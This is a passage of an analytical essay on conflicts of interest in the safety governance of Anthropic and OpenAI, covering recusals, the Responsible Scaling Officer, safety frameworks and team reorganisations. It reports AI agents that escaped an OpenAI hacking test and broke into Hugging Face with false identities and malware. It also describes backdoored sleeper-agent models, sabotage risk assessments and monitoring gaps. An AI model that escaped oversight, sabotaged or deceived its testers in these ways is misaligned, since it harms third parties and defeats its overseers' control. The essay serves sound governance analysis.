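The foundation said in a footnote to its announcement that Christiano, in his government role, will "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal from OpenAI matters prevents him from helping to make government decisions about a company he helps to govern. The recusal from evaluations also covers tests of other companies' models. Without it, he could help OpenAI by being strict with Anthropic or Google, or learn about their unreleased models from government tests.

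These terms protect the government's decisions from his role at OpenAI. The footnote contains no matching rule for decisions at OpenAI that affect CAISI, such as how much access to give its testers or how to respond to their findings. He could recuse himself from those too, but the foundation did not announce that he would.

His remaining work for the government could also affect OpenAI. CAISI advises on standards for the whole industry, and a standard that applies to every lab might not count as an "OpenAI-related" matter. A rule that was cheap for OpenAI to follow but expensive for a smaller rival would help OpenAI even if it didn't mention OpenAI. He will also still know what he learned from evaluations before his recusal, though confidentiality duties may limit how he can use it.

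Christiano's work outside government could also create conflicts. On the committee, he may have to judge models trained with methods that descend from his own, or weigh findings from METR, which grew out of the group he started. The announcement did not address either situation, his pay, or any financial interest he may have in OpenAI. A financial interest would be fairly easy to disclose and limit, but his attachment to particular methods is harder to address. The foundation chose him for his expertise in those methods, and he would have little left to review if he withdrew whenever RLHF was relevant.

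The recusal also deprives the government of expertise. Evaluating frontier models was a large part of Christiano's work at CAISI and its predecessor, and he can no longer do it there. The FDA's advisory committees lost expertise in the same way. CAISI has lost only one evaluator, but few people have his experience of building, testing and regulating these models.

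## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Christiano's recusal keeps two of his jobs apart, at least on paper, whereas Anthropic has deliberately combined two such jobs. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's main policy on catastrophic risk and helps decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, are co-founders who became known for showing that AI models improve predictably as they grow. Both kept senior technical jobs while serving as the officer.

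### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and eight colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power, as long as the model was not limited by a shortage of the other two. The loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters reduce it by about 16%. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one, so a company could estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

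Scaling laws do not forecast when a model will be able to do something dangerous, which a safety officer needs to know. Kaplan and his colleagues also made an important mistake when they advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on bigger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same computing power on less text. Finding the mistake took people who could train large models, which supports the case for expert reviewers, but these experts worked for a competitor.

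OpenAI used the finding in GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the effort, and Kaplan and McCandlish were among the co-authors. In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when people considered a training run on a few dozen chips large. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should go as fast as possible and not release the model immediately. In 2021 he, Kaplan, McCandlish and several others founded Anthropic.

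### Whether safety research needs frontier models

*Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 Anthropic essay, explained why a company worried about AI would build it. Kaplan (2023) made the same case to the US Senate in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. He argued that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. He expected that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. He added that using someone else's model is not enough, because a lab must develop models itself to study their inner workings or retrain them.

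Kaplan acknowledged that research motivated by safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. He called the choice a balancing act.

Critics reply that Anthropic's founders helped create the race they now say they must take part in. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, but had not scaled it up as aggressively as OpenAI. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and that Google's leaders treated the matter as an emergency only after ChatGPT. On this account, the founders published both the evidence that scaling works and a striking example of it. Some critics think Anthropic is now repeating the pattern. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed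 a statement accusing the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

Amodei's answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes its rivals to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he encourages this partly by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says these companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

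His view has better evidence behind it than his own anecdotes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This shows that rivals copied a kind of document, but not that the safety gained outweighed the time lost. The founders also had a large personal stake in believing that it did.

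### What the officer can do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, covers risks such as a model helping to make biological weapons or acting on its own against its developers' wishes. McCandlish was the first Responsible Scaling Officer while also chief technology officer. Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. The current policy describes the post without naming its holder. However, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the 2026 revision, lists the chief science officer among those with a veto, which suggests that Kaplan still held the post then.

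Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Staff experts write it and colleagues criticise it. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may train or release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Christiano once served, chooses a majority of the company's directors.

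| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves risk reports and decisions on models with the chief executive; interprets the policy; reviews major contracts; oversees resources for carrying out the policy | Needs the board's approval to change the policy |
| Chief executive | Shares the final decision with the officer; proposes policy changes with the officer | Same |
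| Board | Approves policy changes; must approve a risk report that relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks | Sees other risk reports only after their approval |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can demand an outside review; must approve the choice of reviewers; must also approve risk reports that rely heavily on rivals' risks | Only advises on policy changes |

The officer has no managerial independence in IEEE's terms. Kaplan helps run the company's research, shares the decision with the chief executive and, as a co-founder, owns part of the business. The procedure does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Its main protection against their bias is that the board and the trust receive the internal criticism along with the decision, so the officer and chief executive cannot easily hide an objection they rejected.

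Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An earlier version of the policy described a process for notifying the officer. Staff can now choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, so many people could notice if the published version is misleading.

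In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that, during the post's first year, it had failed several times to follow its own policy to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, which can make a model look less capable than it is. The company judged that the lapses had created little risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. Anthropic was candid in disclosing the lapses, but the people responsible for following the rules had also proposed loosening them.

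One of the lapses also shows how little scaling laws help forecast danger. The original policy called for tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin that covered a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic admitted that it could not predict this margin with confidence and had relied on observation and rough estimates. Its founders were among the world's leading experts on how loss changes with scale, but they could not use that expertise to predict when a dangerous ability would appear.

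### The ASL-3 decision

Until 2026 the policy sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if, for instance, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon.

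Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated them. The company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, evaluated versions of Opus 4 and summarised the results. Another internal group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, reviewed and criticised the summary. Kaplan and Amodei received the summary and the critique, and made the decision. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested the model before its release.

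One of the main pieces of evidence was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points either way. People using Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%.

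Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4. On 22 May 2025 it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, and kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level. Kaplan told *TIME* that, according to the company's modelling, someone might be able to use such a model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

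Two people with a commercial interest in the opposite answer interpreted uncertain evidence cautiously. But this was not a hard test of their willingness to stop a launch, because Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards since at least October 2024 and could activate them the same day it released the model. If the safeguards had not been ready, the same evidence would have meant a delay.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights (its parameters). The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change may have been a sensible admission that no company could yet stop such people, but it also made the standard easier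 to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

A larger problem came to light only in 2026. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, smaller models that scan conversations and block help with weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks too weak to stop even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so finding any misuse later would have meant searching the raw transcripts.

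Under the officer's process, Anthropic had considered whether Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards and arguably reached the right answer, but for 11 months nobody made sure the safeguards covered everyone who could use the models. This can be explained without a theory about the founders' motives. An outside auditor who checked the list of people with access might have caught the gap without knowing anything about training models.

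### The internal critics and the sabotage report

Anthropic set up the Alignment Stress-Testing team to attack the company's own alignment methods and evaluations. Evan Hubinger, who announced it in January 2024, had come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment. The team's first major paper, *Sleeper Agents*, described models its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the models from inserting the flaws.

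A team with this job has much of the access that builders have, but it isn't loyal to their methods, because it succeeds by showing that a colleague's method fails. Its members still work for Anthropic, and many presumably own shares in it. Their criticism informs the officer's decision, but they cannot block a release.

In 2025 the team reviewed a pilot assessment by other Anthropic researchers of whether the company's models might commit sabotage, for example by secretly weakening safety research or hiding flaws in code. This danger is harder to measure than help with weapons. The researchers studied the models in use that summer, chiefly Opus 4, and concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR also reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews with it in October.

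Both sets of reviewers largely accepted the conclusion, but they doubted that the evidence and reasoning supported it as well as the report claimed, and that Anthropic could use similar arguments for more capable models. The second doubt is important because an argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to deceive its testers will stop working at some point, and the company might not notice when.

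The pilot led to a change in practice. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the new version of the policy later that month required regular risk reports with a wider scope.

METR's reviews of those later reports contain more specific disagreements. METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research and development, which covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much for people to control. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys of how staff use its models, with different framing, a larger sample and more detailed answer options. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR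 published one review of the report as it had received it and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and told readers to rely on the first.

The surveys matter because they allow the conflict of interest to affect the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments had become more subjective than it would like. If the assessment depends partly on what employees think of the models they build and use, even a careful officer must rely on evidence from insiders.

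METR also disagreed with the company about a threshold in the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The policy requires outside review when a report on a "highly capable" model has significant redactions, and a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research. The people whose work is under review therefore help decide whether a review is required, although the trust can demand one anyway.

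Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another section of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. METR staff have since worked inside Anthropic with more access. METR accepts no payment for reviews, although companies give it free use of their models.

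The reviewers have repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that risk was low while disputing the company's reasoning. The insiders may have been right and merely explained themselves poorly. But METR has mostly judged evidence that Anthropic collected, so both could have missed a problem that the tests were not designed to find.

### Version 3 and the end of the promise

In his 2023 statement to the Senate, Kaplan said that under the original policy, if the company's models outgrew its safety measures, it would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. He regarded this as a strength, because a company that wanted to keep scaling would have to solve the safety problems first.

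Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of the policy. Kaplan told *TIME* that he did not think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. He added that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes this remark.

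The policy explains this reasoning more fully. The risk to society depends on every developer, so if one company stops while less careful rivals continue, the rivals set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research or influence the others. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aspires to follow the second list but does not promise to do so alone. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before ever having to stop because of it.

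The company also added new duties, including the risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals that it grades itself against. In April, version 3.2 gave the trust its powers over outside review.

Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. One commenter quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said that a company would delay development "if needed" until its safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic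 closely believed it had broken its commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, objected that the change had damaged the credibility of safety promises. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, but only a D+ for its approach to existential risk. The institute urged the company to reverse its "walk-back" on pausing and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Reviewers thought moving goalposts across the industry had undermined safety frameworks generally.

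Part of this criticism holds even if Kaplan is right about competition. A promise to stop is useful mainly because others can rely on it when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. If the company can withdraw it then, rivals and governments have little reason to plan around it. But a promise the company expected to break would also have misled them, and Anthropic at least announced the change.

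### Judgement, self-interest or competition

The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. These companies have different leaders and safety arrangements, so competition probably explains much of what happened at Anthropic too. An officer at Anthropic who had never trained a model might have proposed the same revision. The change is therefore better evidence of the pressures on labs than of failings particular to capability researchers.

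The timing looks worse, because Anthropic dropped the promise two weeks after saying it was finding it hard to rule out an important threshold. That is when one would expect a conflict of interest to have the most influence. But a company acting in good faith could also discover that a rule is unworkable only when it is about to apply.

Someone who has trained many models may well be better at judging whether a model can deceive its testers, which is a technical question. But the decision also required a judgement about business and politics: whether rivals would carry on if Anthropic stopped. A physicist who discovered scaling laws has no special authority on that question, and he has a clear interest in one answer. We would have more reason to call the decision good judgement if people with the same confidential information but no stake in the company had reached the same conclusion. The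 members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust come closest to this description. The policy requires the board to consult them about changes, and publishing their advice on version 3 would help outsiders judge the decision.

A commitment like Microsoft's bug bar, made before anyone knows how the next model performs, would also help. The current policy instead calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and Anthropic admits that developers may differ widely on what makes a good assessment.

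Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Keeping this promise would require a sacrifice, and Anthropic would find it hard to blame competition if it refused to delay. But Amodei himself writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition about competitors may never be met.

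In late November 2026 Anthropic delayed anyway. In a passage from his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that Anthropic planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, and that OpenAI announced a similar delay within hours.

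This counts against the view that the founders will always put speed first. It also weakens Kaplan's argument from February, since Anthropic decided to slow down without a binding agreement that its rivals would do the same. The cost is harder to judge. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls the share sale the largest on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on news of the delay. A lost lead could still be expensive, but investors evidently did not think that the delay would hurt the company. Anthropic will face a harder test if the six weeks run out before the security and alignment work is finished.

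## OpenAI: from a separate alignment team to one head of research and safety

Since 2023, Anthropic has kept its safety policy under a co-founder with a senior technical job, while OpenAI has changed its arrangements several times. In 2023 OpenAI set up a separate team for long-term alignment research, co-led by one of the field's most admired capability researchers. By July 2026 it had put its safety teams under an executive who was also responsible for research.

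### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. The team had four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people, and planned to do it partly by building an AI system that could carry out alignment research.

Its two leaders had different backgrounds. Ilya Sutskever had helped build AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success in 2012 persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, and had co-written the papers on the first GPT models. He co-founded OpenAI and remained its chief scientist while leading the team. Jan Leike had worked mainly on alignment. While at DeepMind, he worked with Christiano on the first RLHF experiments, and he later helped lead OpenAI's work on InstructGPT.

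In 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. That was generous at the time, but the amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI's computing power grew. After a tenfold increase, it would be only 2%.

The team's best-known experiment had a weak model supervise a strong one, to imitate how people will one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and with an extra technique it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment required retraining GPT-4, which outsiders could not do, and this supports Kaplan's argument that some safety research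 has to happen inside a frontier lab.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* in May 2024 that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. These people were anonymous, and OpenAI had not published a way of counting the share, so outsiders could not check the claim. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months.

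Sutskever had lost much of his influence by then. In November 2023 he and three other directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board. He left the company in May 2024 without criticising its safety work, and soon founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence.

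Leike resigned at the same time, explaining that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. The Next Web quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into its four-year plan, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

Sutskever's prestige probably helped win OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for the new team. He sat on the board when OpenAI made the promise, and a company is unlikely to offer that much to a new team led by someone unknown. His prestige did much less to get the promise kept. According to published accounts, the team had to request its share from executives who also had products to launch, so it lacked what IEEE calls financial independence.

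The timing allows a more favourable reading, because Leike complained mainly about the months after Sutskever lost his standing, and a leader who had kept his might have got more for the team. But that would mean the team's budget depended on its leader's relationship with the chief executive, which is poor protection for a team that may need to disagree with him.

### Moves between capability and safety posts

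After Leike left, OpenAI made John Schulman the scientific lead for alignment. Schulman, another co-founder, had invented the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT and helped lead the post-training of ChatGPT. About three months later, he too left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research.

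This is hard to reconcile with Leike's account. One explanation is that the two had asked for different things. Schulman had worked on OpenAI's main product, and the company needed the methods he knew best anyway. Leike's team was preparing for systems that did not yet exist. If so, a capability researcher in charge of safety may find it easier to get resources for safety work that resembles capability research. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

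Aleksander Madry moved in the other direction, from safety work to capability research. He was an MIT professor known for research on making neural networks resist inputs designed to fool them. In October 2023 he became the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a research project on AI reasoning, the kind of work that soon produced much more capable models. The company said he would still contribute to safety.

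Safety Systems, the team that handled everyday safety, had leaders from both capability and safety backgrounds. Lilian Weng had worked on robotics and applied research at OpenAI before she took over the team, and she later followed Murati to Thinking Machines Lab. Her successor in 2024, Johannes Heidecke, had joined OpenAI as an AI safety analyst in 2021, according to The Next Web. He left in July 2026.

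These moves create the same problem as Michael Weinblatt's contract with Merck after the Vioxx trial, because a safety leader may hope for a research post next year. None of them is evidence that anyone softened a judgement.

The leaders' short tenures may have done more damage than their backgrounds. Madry ran Preparedness for nine months, and Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, ran it for about five. Someone who leaves that soon may never see how the models they assessed behave once millions of people use them, and a company can more easily forget a promise when the person who received it has left.

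### The Preparedness Framework's chain of review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's main rules on catastrophic risk. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

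Before a release, staff run automated tests and write a report on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

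| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Test the model and write the reports | Report to the head of research and safety |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges capabilities and safeguards; recommends what to do | Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, and can reject its advice or decide without it |
| Chief executive, or someone he designates | Makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk and provides resources | The board can reverse the decision |
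| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Can review decisions and demand reports | Depends largely on what the company tells it |

Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by failing to make a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can decide without waiting for one, so the group has less power than Microsoft's security advisers or even NASA's analysts.

The Future of Life Institute has called on OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. This would turn the group's advice into a veto, which would be most useful when a release is commercially urgent. But a veto alone would not make the group independent, because its members are OpenAI leaders and the executives they would be blocking could replace them within a year. Members would also need longer terms or appointment by the board.

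The board's committee is further from commercial pressure. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Christiano joined it in September 2026. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release. But here too, expertise comes with industry ties. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI models resist attack, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan. These tests were a small part of the evidence on that model. The framework's appendix on decision-making contains no rule on recusal, though OpenAI may have one elsewhere.

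The framework also lets OpenAI decide when to involve independent evaluators, which it will do if it judges that a model needs deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. Any employee, by contrast, can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still linked to the 2025 update. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, said the company was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2025 rules are probably still in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, also refers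 readers to those rules on how the company makes release decisions.

### The July merger and the Preparedness dispute

Heidecke's departure coincided with the merger of safety and research under Mia Glaese. Before joining OpenAI, Glaese led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot trained with RLHF to follow a list of rules. Mark Chen, the chief research officer who announced the change, has a background in capability research and was the first author of the 2021 paper on Codex, an early model for writing code.

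Chen mainly argued that safety work should be part of building a model from the start. He thought the older practice risked making safety a last check before launch, when problems are hard to fix and everyone is waiting. Critics, as summarised by The Next Web, said that a safety team within the research organisation is less free to disagree and has less power to delay or stop a launch. The article adds that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, so the change may have been smaller than the new title suggests.

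On paper, the Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations and the chief executive still decides, as before the merger. But the people who collect the evidence now answer to someone with research goals to meet, and the advisory group can judge only the reports it receives. The framework also allows the chief executive to designate someone else to make the final decision. It does not bar him from choosing Glaese or Chen, in which case the person managing the testers would also rule on their results. OpenAI has not said whether Altman has designated anyone.

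Within weeks there was a second dispute, over the Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, who had taken over from Heidecke as interim head of safety systems.

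Both sides say that senior staff now handle the risks by subject, but they disagree about whether those staff still form a team. Scandinaro, who had led the team, moved to studying what might happen if AI systems improve themselves. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, lists a Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it, but OpenAI's reply did not say who, if anyone, now holds that post.

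Dividing the work among specialists may get problems fixed sooner, but some dangers involve more than one specialty. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model with strong hacking skills that can also act alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring, weakening its protection against every other risk. A cyber specialist could correctly rate the model's hacking skills and an alignment researcher its behaviour, without either being responsible for the combined risk. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are now best placed to consider the two ratings together.

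### The attack on Hugging Face

A combination of this kind had already done harm. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped an OpenAI test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, and an unreleased OpenAI model. It says that OpenAI learned of the attack a week later, whereas The Next Web says that the breakout went unnoticed for months. Both could be right if the agents escaped long before the attack.

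The test was meant to measure a danger, but it harmed another company. According to The Next Web, the agents worked together, used false identities and planted malware on the site.

OpenAI already had a monitoring system that might have caught the agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated on models its own staff used and on its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. It had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so nobody was monitoring it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

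Pachocki had led the development of GPT-4 and succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Few people have more experience of how models improve with training. His explanation is a problem for the argument that builders are the best judges of danger, though someone with less experience might not have guessed better. Anthropic's founders had similar difficulty predicting how much more training it would take to make a model dangerous.

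The attack is also weak evidence against the merger. OpenAI presumably chose which tests to monitor before July, while Heidecke, a safety specialist, was running Safety Systems and Preparedness was clearly a team. Neither the builders nor the safety specialists closed the gap in monitoring. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. It had put stronger safeguards on customers' use of the models than on its own, much as Anthropic had left its weapons filters off for contractors.

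OpenAI has not named anyone who decided to leave those tests unmonitored, and possibly nobody did. The tests could have gone unmonitored if the rule on monitoring covered only training runs.

The company was much clearer about what should happen next time. Automated monitors now examine the models' internal activity and actions, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If these teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work, without having to persuade an executive first. Researchers take part in the decision, but they are not supposed to keep a run going merely because the evidence is unclear.

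OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The 20% it promised Superalignment was a share of all the company's computing power, so the two figures are not comparable. Still, it is striking that OpenAI accepted a large, continuing increase in computing power for safety within weeks of a public failure, after reportedly refusing much of what its chief scientist's team had asked for.

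### The August slowdown

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI paused any work on its forthcoming model Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the attack, but OpenAI had found in several days of testing that it was much better at hacking than its predecessors. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

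Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay was the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the attack, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Meanwhile, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So for a time OpenAI was the more cautious of the two labs, even though its structure had been more heavily criticised.

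The slowdown supports Chen's case in one respect. Testers found a problem during development, and within days the company changed how its researchers worked. A department that saw only finished models would have found the problem later. The decision was also based on a threshold that OpenAI had written down at least 16 months earlier, before anyone knew which model would reach it or what a delay would cost.

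It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, when a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI could also argue that its new security requirements were the Critical standard, but this cannot be checked against the *Preparedness Framework*, whose appendix describes safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update that document before any model became Critical, but it did not do so in time.

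Within four weeks, OpenAI both set the standard and judged that it had met it. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

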